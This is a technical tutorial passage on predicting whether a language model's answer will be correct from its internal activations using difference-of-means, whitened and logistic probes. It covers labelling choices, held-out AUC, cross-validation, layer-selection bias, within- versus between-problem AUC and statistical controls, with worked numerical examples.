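# Finding directions in model activations that predict success: difference of means, whitened mean difference and logistic probes

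## Predicting a model's success from its activations

A large language model, a neural network that continues text, computes long lists of numbers called activations as it processes a question. These activations carry some information about whether its answer will be right. A single vector, called a *direction*, can often extract part of that information. Multiplying the activation by the direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score that serves as evidence of success. Researchers can compute such a direction in several simple ways, all using a set of activations labelled success or failure.

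Some researchers want to predict a model's success for practical reasons. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them adds little computation, and *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no measurable delay from it. *HARISSA* uses the readings to decide which model should answer a question (routing) and when to pass the question to a person (abstaining). In its family of four models, the smallest answers a medical exam question in 5.8 seconds and gets half of them right, while the largest takes 29.9 seconds and gets 88% right, so it makes sense to skip the small model when it seems likely to fail. By passing 8.7% of the exam questions to a person, the single-model system avoided 32% of the wrong answers it would have given. Other researchers want to know what the model represents. If one direction separates the questions a model can answer from those it cannot,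 then the model represents something related to its competence in a simple form.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model assigns each token a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

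In most current models, each layer adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum at one token position is the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is the activation that researchers usually read. This activation is a vector of d numbers, where d is fixed for each model, and there is one for every layer at every token position. Most studies that predict success use only the last position of the prompt, because attention gives it access to all earlier positions and the model computes its first output token from it. Even from this one position, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers per question, or 59,392 numbers in total.

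The dot product of an activation and a direction gives a score. For example, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (1, 0, 2) give 1×2 + 0×(−1) + 2×0.5 = 3. A second activation, (0.5, 3, 0.5), scores 1.5, so the first question is ranked as the more likely success. Doubling the direction would double both scores without changing the ranking, which depends only on the direction's orientation. The two activations differ most in their second entry, but this doesn't affect the scores because the direction's second entry is zero. The scores are not probabilities, and converting them into probabilities takes a further step, calibration, which needs more labelled examples.

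### What counts as success

A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives one fixed answer per question. At higher temperatures, the model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so "the model succeeded" needs a definition. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses four. The table calculates them for five attempts (K = 5) at each of two imaginary questions, one that the model gets right 30% of the time and one that it gets right 70% of the time. The majority row assumes that all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer.

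| Label | Counts as success when | 30% question | 70% question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | the single greedy answer is right | fixed at 0 or 1 | fixed at 0 or 1 |
| Majority of K | the most frequent of K answers is right | 16% chance | 84% chance |
| Pass@K | at least one of K answers is right | 83% chance | 99.8% chance |
| Success rate | no cut-off: the share of K answers that are right | 0.3 on average | 0.7 on average |

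The labels classify different questions as failures. Under Pass@5, the 30% question usually counts as a success. The remaining failures are mostly questions the model almost never solves, so a direction fitted to these labels separates those questions from the rest. Majority voting amplifies the model's existing tendency to get a question right or wrong. If the wrong answers differ from one another, however, the right answer can win with two votes out of five, and the 30% question succeeds more often than the table shows. The greedy label depends on a single greedy attempt, which may fail on a question that most random attempts get right.

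A success rate keeps the most information but requires many attempts. For the 30% question, an estimate from five attempts has a standard error of about 0.20, compared with 0.06 from fifty. Lugoloobi's group had enough compute for only five attempts per question with their largest model. A label from one random attempt is even noisier. The 30% question is labeled a success three times in ten regardless of its activation, which limits how well any direction can predict such labels.

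Grading rules also affect the label. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) graded one small model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 output tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct, while 94.2% of its readable answers were correct with a limit of 448. Many of the answers marked wrong under the shorter limit had been cut off before they were finished, so a direction fitted to those labels would partly predict whether a solution is long.

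### Before the answer, after it, or on someone else's text

The idea that a model could predict its own success owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from Anthropic by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). It distinguishes P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, from P(True), which is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were correct, they included the question in the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown, which amounts to labeling it with its success rate. They also cite a warning from Owain Evans that a high success rate can occur without knowledge. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks an integer at random, it will be right about three times in four.

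Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a whole 52-billion-parameter model, together with a small added output, to predict which questions it could answer. After training on trivia, it separated trivia questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUC of 0.864. (AUC is the chance that a random success scores above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained predictor's AUC was 0.606, rising to 0.853 when LAMBADA was among the training tasks. A model fine-tuned this way may learn to predict more about its success than its original activations contain. Later studies left the model frozen. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used a difference of means at the question's last token, and Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic probes at the end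 of the prompt.

A direction read at the end of the prompt cannot distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one at the same question, because every attempt starts from the same activation and the random draws come afterwards. At most, it can predict how often the model succeeds on that question, and much of that may reflect difficulty that would be the same for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of equal size and different training data. Model A's average P(IK), the predicted probability that it knows the answer, was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on questions that only B got right; model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477. The prediction therefore contains some information specific to each model, though not much.

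Activations predict success better after the answer than before it. In a 4-billion-parameter model, Alkiek and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.63 on medical exam questions from the last prompt token and 0.83 from the last token of the finished answer. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.92. A separate classifier that saw only the text of the question scored 0.53 on the medical set and 0.74 on the puzzles. The text of a puzzle therefore reveals more about its difficulty than the text of a medical question, which is hard or easy depending on whether this model has stored the relevant fact. They had fine-tuned the model to make the activations at both positions predictive, which raised the finished-answer AUC by 0.12 on the medical set and the prompt AUC by at most 0.04. Without those gains, the finished-answer AUC is still higher by roughly 0.1.

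Waiting for more tokens does not always improve the prediction. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), on predicting hallucination (false content in the model's output), reports an AUC of 0.663 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia before the first token and 0.580 four tokens later. In Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC fell from 0.630 to 0.601. The signal may weaken because the model usually hasn't stated its answer a few words into a reply, and the activations at that position are now also used to predict the next word.

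Readings taken during the reasoning are the hardest to classify as predictions or checks, because models often state a conclusion well before the final-answer line. In Kirin's data, 56% of 1,557 readable answers to logic puzzles gave the correct conclusion before that line, so a direction read just before it may only reflect whether an existing answer is correct. Kirin therefore ran a stricter test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe got an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens. Attempts at the same question have diverged by this stage, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A reading of the prompt alone could not separate these attempts, because both share the same prompt. The same paired test was inconclusive on GSM8K.

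Many papers fit directions to text that the model did not write, typically statements or answers from a dataset, marked true or false. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) does this with paired factual and hallucinated texts and reaches an AUC of 0.952, far above most figures for predicting success. The label in this setting describes the text, so it is the same for every model that reads it, even one that could never have produced the right answer itself. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to this setting. A model's own mistakes are also harder to detect than a dataset's, because a model tends to rate its own samples as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size judged samples from smaller models more easily.

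The fitted direction depends on the text around the statements, even when the statements stay the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares directions fitted on bare statements with directions fitted after an instruction to judge correctness. Changing the last token from a colon to a full stop barely changed the direction, but removing the closing cue "Answer" brought it back close to the direction from bare statements. A direction that works on dataset text is therefore only a candidate for predicting success until someone tests it on the model's own attempts.

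### The pipeline and its notation

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) applies the whole procedure to 444 programming problems, using a model with 36 layers and d = 2,560.

1. Run the model on each prompt. Di Cicco took one first attempt per problem.
2. Store the activations by layer and position, here the last prompt token at layers 29 to 36.
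3. Grade the answers. Unit tests, small programs that check the output of the code, passed 178 attempts and failed 266.
4. Fit a direction on part of the data, here a random 80% of the problems, and choose the layer within that part as well.
5. Score the remaining problems and compare the scores with the grades. Over 50 random splits the average AUC was 0.881.

Prompt length alone reached an AUC of 0.657, so some of the signal could have come from length. After Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of length from every coordinate, the AUC was still 0.842.

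Small decisions in these steps change the result. Step 3 needs a rule for answers that the grader cannot parse and for "I don't know", which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted as wrong. Turning success rates into yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off, which Kadavath and colleagues set at 0.5 when they computed AUC. If a question has several attempts, step 4 must keep them all on the same side of the split. Kirin traced inflated results in earlier work to a random split that put near-copies of test examples into the training data.

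The symbols are these:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | the activation: d numbers from one layer at one token position |
| y | the success label: 1 for a correct attempt, 0 for an incorrect one |
| μ₁, μ₀ | the mean activation of the successes and of the failures |
| δ | the difference μ₁ − μ₀ |
| Σ | the within-class covariance, a d × d matrix of how activations vary and co-vary among examples with the same label, pooled over both labels |
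| w | the direction; the probe score of an example is the dot product of w and h |

Papers differ on the sign of the direction. Lee and colleagues label hallucinated text as 1, so their δ points towards error, and a reader has to flip it before comparing it with directions that point towards success.

The methods differ only in how they get w in step 4. In the difference of means, w is the average activation for successes minus the average activation for failures. The whitened mean difference corrects that vector for the covariance of the activations, so that coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to success count for less. A logistic probe is a logistic regression trained to predict the label from the activation, and its weights are w.

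## Measuring a direction with held-out AUC

A difference of means, a whitened difference and a logistic probe produce vectors of different lengths, so their scores lie on different scales. A fair comparison needs a measure that depends only on how well each score ranks successes above failures. Most researchers use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and compute it on examples not used to fit the direction.

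### Counting pairs

Suppose three successes have probe scores of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three failures have scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. There are nine ways to pair a success with a failure. The successes at 2.1 and 1.4 score above all three failures, and the success at 0.3 scores above two of them, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order. The AUC is 8/9, or 0.889. A tied pair would count as half.

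AUC gets its name because it is also the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of successes scoring above a threshold against the share of failures scoring above it, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. In the example, the curve rises to 2/3 as the threshold passes the successes at 2.1 and 1.4, moves right by 1/3 at the failure with score 1.0, rises to 1 at the last success and then moves right to the edge. The area under it is (1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1) = 8/9.

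Multiplying every score by 10 and adding 5 turns the successes into 26, 19 and 8 and the failures into 15, 7 and 0. Eight of the nine pairs are still in the right order. AUC doesn't depend on the length of the direction or on any constant added to the scores, so the three methods can be compared without rescaling. AUC also doesn't require a threshold, but accuracy does. In the original scores, a threshold of 0.5 classifies four of the six examples correctly and a threshold of 1.2 classifies five. Reversing the direction does change the AUC, from 8/9 to 1/9.

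### The formula for Gaussian scores

If the scores of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance, AUC depends on a single number. Write wᵀh for the dot product of w and h. The successes have a mean score of wᵀμ₁, the failures have a mean score of wᵀμ₀, and the gap between them is wᵀδ. The variance of the score within each class is wᵀΣw. The separation is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

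d′ = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

Now draw one success and one failure at random and subtract the failure's score from the success's. The result is Gaussian with mean wᵀδ. Its variance is 2wᵀΣw, because the variances of independent draws add up. The pair is in the right order when the result is positive, which has probability

AUC = Φ(wᵀδ / √(2wᵀΣw)) = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

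| d′ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.760 | 0.856 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 4, and δ = (1, 1). The direction (1, 1) has a gap of 2 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so d′ is 2/√5 = 0.894 and the AUC is 0.736. The direction (1, 0) has half the gap but a variance of only 1, so d′ is 1 and the AUC is 0.760. It predicts slightly better despite the smaller gap because it leaves out the noisier coordinate.

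If the two classes have different score variances, the formula still holds with the average of those variances in place of wᵀΣw. If the scores aren't Gaussian, the formula is only an approximation, but the pair count is still exact.

### Keeping test problems out of the fit

AUC on the examples used for fitting is almost useless here. Di Cicco fitted each direction on about 355 programming problems, and each activation had 2,560 coordinates. When there are more coordinates than examples, some direction can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random.

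Cross-validation gives every problem a held-out score. Researchers divide the problems into, say, five folds, fit a direction on four of them, score the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been scored. All attempts at one problem have to stay in the same fold, since the direction could otherwise get a high AUC by encoding which test problems the model tends to pass.

Leakage of this kind usually raises the score but can also lower it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the test example resembled a training example with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer fell to 24%, far below guessing. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

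Each fold also has its own fitted direction, and scores from different directions aren't strictly comparable. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, reports average AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 with shuffled labels, where AUC should be 0.5, when each fold's AUC is computed separately. Pooling the scores from all folds into one AUC lowered the average to 0.48–0.49 for telling native from non-native readers, and to 0.41 when the folds also had unequal shares of the two groups. One likely reason is that a fold with many successes leaves fewer for training, so a predictor with an intercept gives that whole fold lower scores, and its successes can then score below failures in other folds. Averaging the AUCs of the separate folds avoids this.

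### Choosing the layer

A model with 36 layers gives 36 directions per method, and more if the token position and the penalty (a setting that limits the size of a logistic probe's weights) also vary. Choosing the direction with the highest test AUC makes the result look better than it is, because the highest of many measurements tends to have a positive sampling error. If 20 layers all have a true AUC of 0.70 and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.03, the highest measured AUC will be about 0.756 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller than this.

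Nested cross-validation removes the bias. An inner loop makes all the choices using only training data, and an outer loop scores the result on data the inner loop never used (*Model validation in machine learning*, 2026). Di Cicco did this with 50 outer splits. The inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, so the average AUC of 0.881 describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting rather than any single layer. It takes less computation to choose the layer once, by cross-validation on the training set, and then score a separate test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a difference of means, which is quick enough to compute for all 32 layers.

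Estimates of the bias differ widely. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) studied probes on models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36, the apparent advantage of an inner layer over the output layer reversed when Jeon and colleagues chose the layer on validation data. Lee and colleagues found a bias of at most 0.010 for language models reading factual and hallucinated text.

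*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports a negligible bias for language models, with differences of +0.005 and −0.026 between ordinary and nested cross-validation. But its ordinary run used a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best of many, so the comparison is weak evidence about layer selection. The bias is probably larger when the test set is small and AUC varies sharply from layer to layer. Di Cicco's eight layers all had cross-validated AUCs between 0.873 and 0.878, so picking the luckiest layer could raise the AUC only slightly.

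### Across problems and within them

With several attempts per problem, an AUC over all attempts mixes two kinds of comparison. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a simple example. Problem A has nine passes and one failure, all with a score of 1. Problem B has one pass and nine failures, all with a score of 0. Together there are 10 passes and 10 failures, which makes 100 pairs:

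| Pair | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on A, failure on B | 81 | 81 |
| Pass on A, failure on A | 9 ties | 4.5 |
| Pass on B, failure on B | 9 ties | 4.5 |
| Pass on B, failure on A | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 90/100 = 0.90. Within each problem every pair is tied, so the within-problem AUC is 0.5. The score identifies the easier problem but contains no information about which attempts at either problem will pass.

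Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as

pooled AUC = λ × within-problem AUC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUC,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. In the example λ is 0.18 and the between-problem AUC is 81/82. Real datasets have many more problems, and λ shrinks accordingly. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied agents, models that work on a task in many steps with tools. For 500 coding tasks with ten attempts each, λ was about 0.07%. A pooled AUC on such data is a between-problem AUC for all practical purposes. If there is only one attempt per problem, as in Di Cicco's data, λ is exactly zero.

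Scoring attempts only by the difficulty of each problem can give a very high pooled AUC. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each of 80,036 agent runs by how often the same model failed the same task and got an AUC of 0.945. Pooling attempts from several models adds more easy pairs, because a strong model's successes outrank a weak model's failures. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that uses each agent's ability but gives every task the same difficulty has an AUC of 0.715.

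Bulut tested whether this explains published results in which a probe predicts success from the first few tokens of reasoning. The data were 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUC was 0.849, but its within-problem AUC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527) on the 22 problems with enough passes and failures to compare. The activations did contain some information about individual attempts, since a probe trained after subtracting each problem's mean activation reached 0.556 at 32 tokens, although much of the signal came from three problems with few failures.

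Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar pattern with logistic probes on the activations of two coding agents, read after one to ten turns. The average within-task AUCs were 0.509 and 0.513. The same code gave an AUC of 1.000 for a feature that directly encoded the outcome, so a broken pipeline can't explain the weak results. For one of the agents, they calculated that the test would probably have detected a true AUC of 0.554 or more, so a smaller effect is still possible.

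On the logic puzzles in Kirin's study, the probe and a baseline built from token probabilities and simple features of the question had almost the same AUC across questions (0.683 and 0.681). Within questions, the probe ordered 74% of pairs correctly (95% interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline ordered 52% correctly. Two predictors with almost the same pooled AUC can therefore contain quite different information.

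The right kind of AUC depends on how the direction will be used. Routing a question to a larger model requires predicting how difficult the question is, so between-problem AUC is the relevant measure. Difficulty is also all that an end-of-prompt direction can predict. Choosing the best of several finished attempts requires within-problem AUC, which can only include problems with at least one success and one failure. These were 41% of the tasks for one of the two agents and 35% for the other. Within-problem AUC therefore describes problems of middling difficulty and may not apply to those the model nearly always passes or fails.

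Researchers also average across problems in different ways. Zhou's group weights each problem equally, while Esfandyaridoulabi's group weights each problem by its number of pairs. In Bulut's data, weighting by failures gave the AUC of 0.496, and weighting by pairs gave 0.515.

If an attempt's difficulty score is the pass rate of the other attempts at its problem, the within-problem AUC is zero by construction and gives no information about the attempts themselves. The score leaves out a correct attempt's own success, so correct attempts score lower than incorrect ones at the same problem. With five successes in ten attempts, a correct attempt scores 4/9 and an incorrect one 5/9.

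### Ranking attempts at the same coding problem

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on comparisons between programs written for the same problem. The researchers used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, and kept only problems with both passing and failing programs. Most of their models are diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time.

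They averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and subtracted the mean activation of all attempts at that problem. The subtraction removes differences between problems from the data used to fit the direction, but it can't change the ranking of test attempts within a problem, because all their scores move by the same amount. They then fitted a difference of means using five-fold cross-validation, with all attempts at a problem in the same fold. Finally, they computed an AUC for each held-out problem and averaged these with equal weights.

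For DiffuCoder-7B, 19 of the 120 problems were usable, which gave 95 attempts at five per problem. The probe's AUC was 0.842. A simple confidence measure, how concentrated the model's token predictions were, reached 0.838. Another measure, which masks the response and computes the probability the model assigns to it, reached 0.798. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary token-by-token model, with 56 problems and 448 attempts, the probe reached 0.677 and the average log-probability of the generated tokens reached 0.703.

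These probe figures are the highest over all layers, chosen on the same held-out scores that the researchers report. The confidence measures involve no choice of layer, so the comparison favours the probe. Choosing the layer this way matters little for whether DiffuCoder's activations contain any signal. If the scores contained no information, the AUC for a problem with P passes and N failures would have variance (P + N + 1)/(12PN), ignoring ties. Over 19 problems with five attempts each, the standard deviation of the average AUC would be between 0.066 and 0.081, depending on how many attempts passed. Even the best of 30 independent layers would typically reach only about 0.67.

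A small selection bias, however, could account for all of the 0.004 lead over the concentration measure. Qwen2.5-Coder's probe fell behind even with that bias in its favor. Miglani and colleagues therefore conclude that the probes offer no consistent benefit over the model's own confidence.

They also list faults in their uncertainty estimates. Their shuffled-label test reused the fitted directions instead of refitting them, their resampling of problems did not keep count of repeated draws, and their code did not average the ranks of tied scores. For these reasons, they make no claims about statistical significance.

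Comparing programs within each problem rules out problem difficulty as an explanation, but a probe could still respond to visible differences in style. Miglani and colleagues checked this by making small edits to working programs, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Some edited programs still passed the tests and others failed. DiffuCoder's probe separated the passing programs from the failing ones with AUCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. The drop from 0.842 on ordinary attempts suggests that broader differences between programs may help the probe there, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two evaluations use different programs.

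### Standard errors and paired comparisons

An AUC from a small test set can be far from its true value. Hanley and McNeil published a standard approximation in 1982. For an AUC of A, with n₁ successes and n₀ failures,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀).

Q₁ is the chance that two random successes both score above one random failure, and Q₂ is the chance that one random success scores above two random failures. The approximation sets Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These terms account for the overlap between pairs. One failure with an unusually high score puts many pairs in the wrong order, so 10,000 pairs contain much less information than 10,000 independent comparisons.

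With A = 0.75 and 100 examples per class, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. The sum in the brackets is 0.19 + 3.71 + 7.96 = 11.86. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.034, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.82. The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. It rises to 0.048 if the same 200 examples are split into 180 successes and 20 failures.

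Di Cicco reports an AUC of 0.881 ± 0.008 over 50 random splits of the same 444 problems. The ±0.008 is the uncertainty in the average over splits, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 444 problems. With 178 successes and 266 failures, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.018 and a 95% interval of about ±0.035, more than four times as wide. This interval is closer to the uncertainty about new problems of the same kind, although it still omits the effect of fitting on a different training set.

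The formula also assumes that examples are independent, but several attempts at the same problem are not. A bootstrap by problem accounts for this by drawing problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, keeping all the attempts at each, and recomputing the AUC. This is repeated a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of these AUCs form the interval. A problem drawn twice has to count twice, which Miglani and colleagues' code handled incorrectly.

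A comparison of two directions should compute both AUCs on each resample and report an interval for their difference. Directions fitted to the same labels tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so the sampling errors in their AUCs largely cancel in the difference. If both AUCs have a standard error of 0.034 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.034 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.015. Treating the AUCs as independent would give 0.048. A lead of 0.04 is therefore 2.6 standard errors in the paired comparison but less than one in the unpaired one. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap can thus miss a real difference between methods.

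A bootstrap of fixed scores doesn't include the variation from fitting the directions again. Kirin shows that this variation can change whether a result is significant. The computer's arbitrary tie-breaking affected which questions went into which fold, so Kirin repeated one comparison with 31 random tie orders. The gain from adding activations to the baseline varied only between 0.052 and 0.064, but its 95% interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 runs.

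### Shuffled labels and random directions

A shuffled-label control repeats the whole procedure with randomly assigned labels. If the average AUC is still above 0.5, information is leaking from the test data or the selection of settings is adding bias. The control only checks the fitting of the direction and the choice of layer if both are repeated for each shuffle. Lee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.500 ± 0.003 from such a control.

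The right way to shuffle the labels also depends on the question. Shuffling labels only among attempts at the same problem preserves each problem's success rate, so the expected pooled AUC can be far above 0.5. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, it was 0.71 for one measure that could be used to identify which program people were reading.

A random-direction control tests whether the fitted direction does better than an arbitrary one. The AUCs of random directions average 0.5, but their spread depends on how the activations vary. If there are 2,500 uncorrelated coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and the classes differ by 2 in the first coordinate only, a typical random direction puts a weight of about 0.67 on that coordinate. The noise from the other coordinates is much larger than the resulting gap between the classes, so the AUC is about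 0.51. If the first coordinate is instead 100 times as large, with a standard deviation of 100 and a gap of 200, the same random direction has a gap of 134 and a standard deviation of about 84. Its AUC is then 0.87, or 0.13 with the opposite sign, so the AUCs of random directions spread over most of the possible range.

Yen encountered a range this wide in a study of a language model that splits biographies into short factual claims. Yen changed a year in each biography and told the model to correct anything it knew to be wrong. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. The label is therefore whether the model restored or copied the year, not whether it succeeded at a task.

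Yen tested whether the model handles this conflict between text and memory in the same way as an older, better-studied kind, question answering with a swapped answer in the passage. Yen scored the new claims with a logistic probe trained only on the older kind, and with 1,000 random directions at each of 21 layers. The table shows the results at four of these layers, with the 97.5th percentile for the random directions.

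| Layer | Probe's AUC | Upper end for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The probe exceeded the range for random directions only at layer 28, where that range was 0.09 to 0.91. At layer 19, the ordinary bootstrap interval was 0.86 to 0.95, well above 0.5, because it measures how much this direction's AUC would vary with other claims, not how common directions with AUCs this high are. For the same reason, generating all the claims again five times barely changed the AUCs at any given layer.

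The shuffled-label control gave a more favourable result. Yen trained 30 probes on the older data with shuffled labels, and the real probe exceeded their range at all four layers in the table. But 30 probes are a small sample, and testing 21 layers gives many chances for a lucky result. Yen therefore drew 2,000 new random directions and applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. Layer 28 passed when Yen drew the directions evenly from all orientations, and when they followed the covariance of the probe's training activations. It failed when they followed the covariance of the claim activations, which makes high-variance orientations more likely.

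Probes fitted directly on the claims reached AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer, so restored and copied years are easy to tell apart, but Yen could not establish that the transferred direction represents a shared mechanism. The result of the random-direction test matters most when researchers want to attach a meaning to the direction. It matters less for prediction alone, because a direction with an AUC of 0.91 on new examples still ranks them well even if many other directions would do as well, provided its sign was fixed beforehand.

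### What AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are accurate. If we replaced the six scores in the first example with probabilities from 0.99 down to 0.94, in the same order, the AUC would still be 0.889, even though three failures would be predicted as near-certain successes. Measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, penalize such errors. In one comparison by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, adding information about the current run to a task's past failure rate raised the pooled AUC from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

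When failures are rare, most of a monitor's flags can also be false alarms even if the AUC is high. Suppose d′ is 2, which gives an AUC of 0.921, and the threshold is halfway between the two means. The monitor then flags 84% of failures and 16% of successes. If the model fails on 500 of 1,000 questions, 84% of the flags are correct. If it fails on only 50, the monitor flags about 42 of those failures and 151 successes, so only 22% of the flags are correct, although the AUC is still 0.921.

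Whether those flags are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with sending a question to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 units and a person, who always answers correctly, costs 1 unit per question. With 50 failures in 1,000 questions, answering everything automatically costs 500. The monitor sends 193 questions to a person and misses 8 failures, which costs about 273 in total. If the person costs 3 units per question, the total rises to about 659, more than the 500 it costs to have no monitor. A higher threshold for raising a flag might still help, but AUC alone isn't enough to choose one.

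How a system combines scores also matters. Zhou and colleagues describe five attempts at a question. Four give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, and one gives the right answer and scores 2. The within-question AUC is 1, but the wrong answer wins a vote weighted by these scores, 4 to 2.

Esfandyaridoulabi's group simulated monitors of known quality on recorded agent runs to estimate how good a prediction must be for early stopping to help. On one set of coding tasks, stopping doubtful runs after five turns increased the number of solved tasks only when the within-task AUC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors they tested at early stages had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.55. On another set of tasks, even perfect predictions did not increase the number solved at budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens.

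## The difference of means

The difference of means is the simplest method for finding a direction. It predicts well when activations vary about equally in every direction, but can predict badly when a few coordinates vary far more than the rest.

### Computing the direction

Take three successes with activations (4, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and three failures with activations (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1).

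1. Average the successes: μ₁ = (3, 2).
2. Average the failures: μ₀ = (1, 1).
3. Subtract: δ = μ₁ − μ₀ = (2, 1).
4. Find the midpoint between the two averages: m = (2, 1.5).
5. To score a new activation, subtract m from it and take the dot product with δ.

Step 5 subtracts the midpoint from a new activation of (3, 0), which gives (1, −1.5). The score is then 2×1 + 1×(−1.5) = 0.5. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also divide the score by the length of δ, which gives 0.22 here. Neither subtracting the midpoint nor dividing by the length of δ changes the AUC.

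The sign of the score tells us which average is closer to the new activation. The squared distances satisfy

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2δᵀ(h − m),

because the ‖h‖² terms cancel. In the example, the squared distances are 5 and 4, and their difference of 1 is twice the score. Predicting success whenever the score is above zero is therefore the same as choosing the class with the nearer average, which statisticians call the nearest-centroid rule. The midpoint is a sensible threshold if successes and failures are equally common and both kinds of mistake cost the same. For a model that succeeds on 90% of questions, the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes is closer to the failures.

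### When it is the best direction

A direction w has separation d′ = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw). Suppose that within each class every coordinate has the same variance σ² and no two coordinates are correlated, so Σ is σ² times the identity matrix. The denominator is then σ‖w‖, and the formula becomes

d′ = (‖δ‖/σ) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and δ. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the best direction is δ itself. A direction 60 degrees away from δ has half the separation. If δ has a d′ of 2, that direction has a d′ of 1, and the AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.760.

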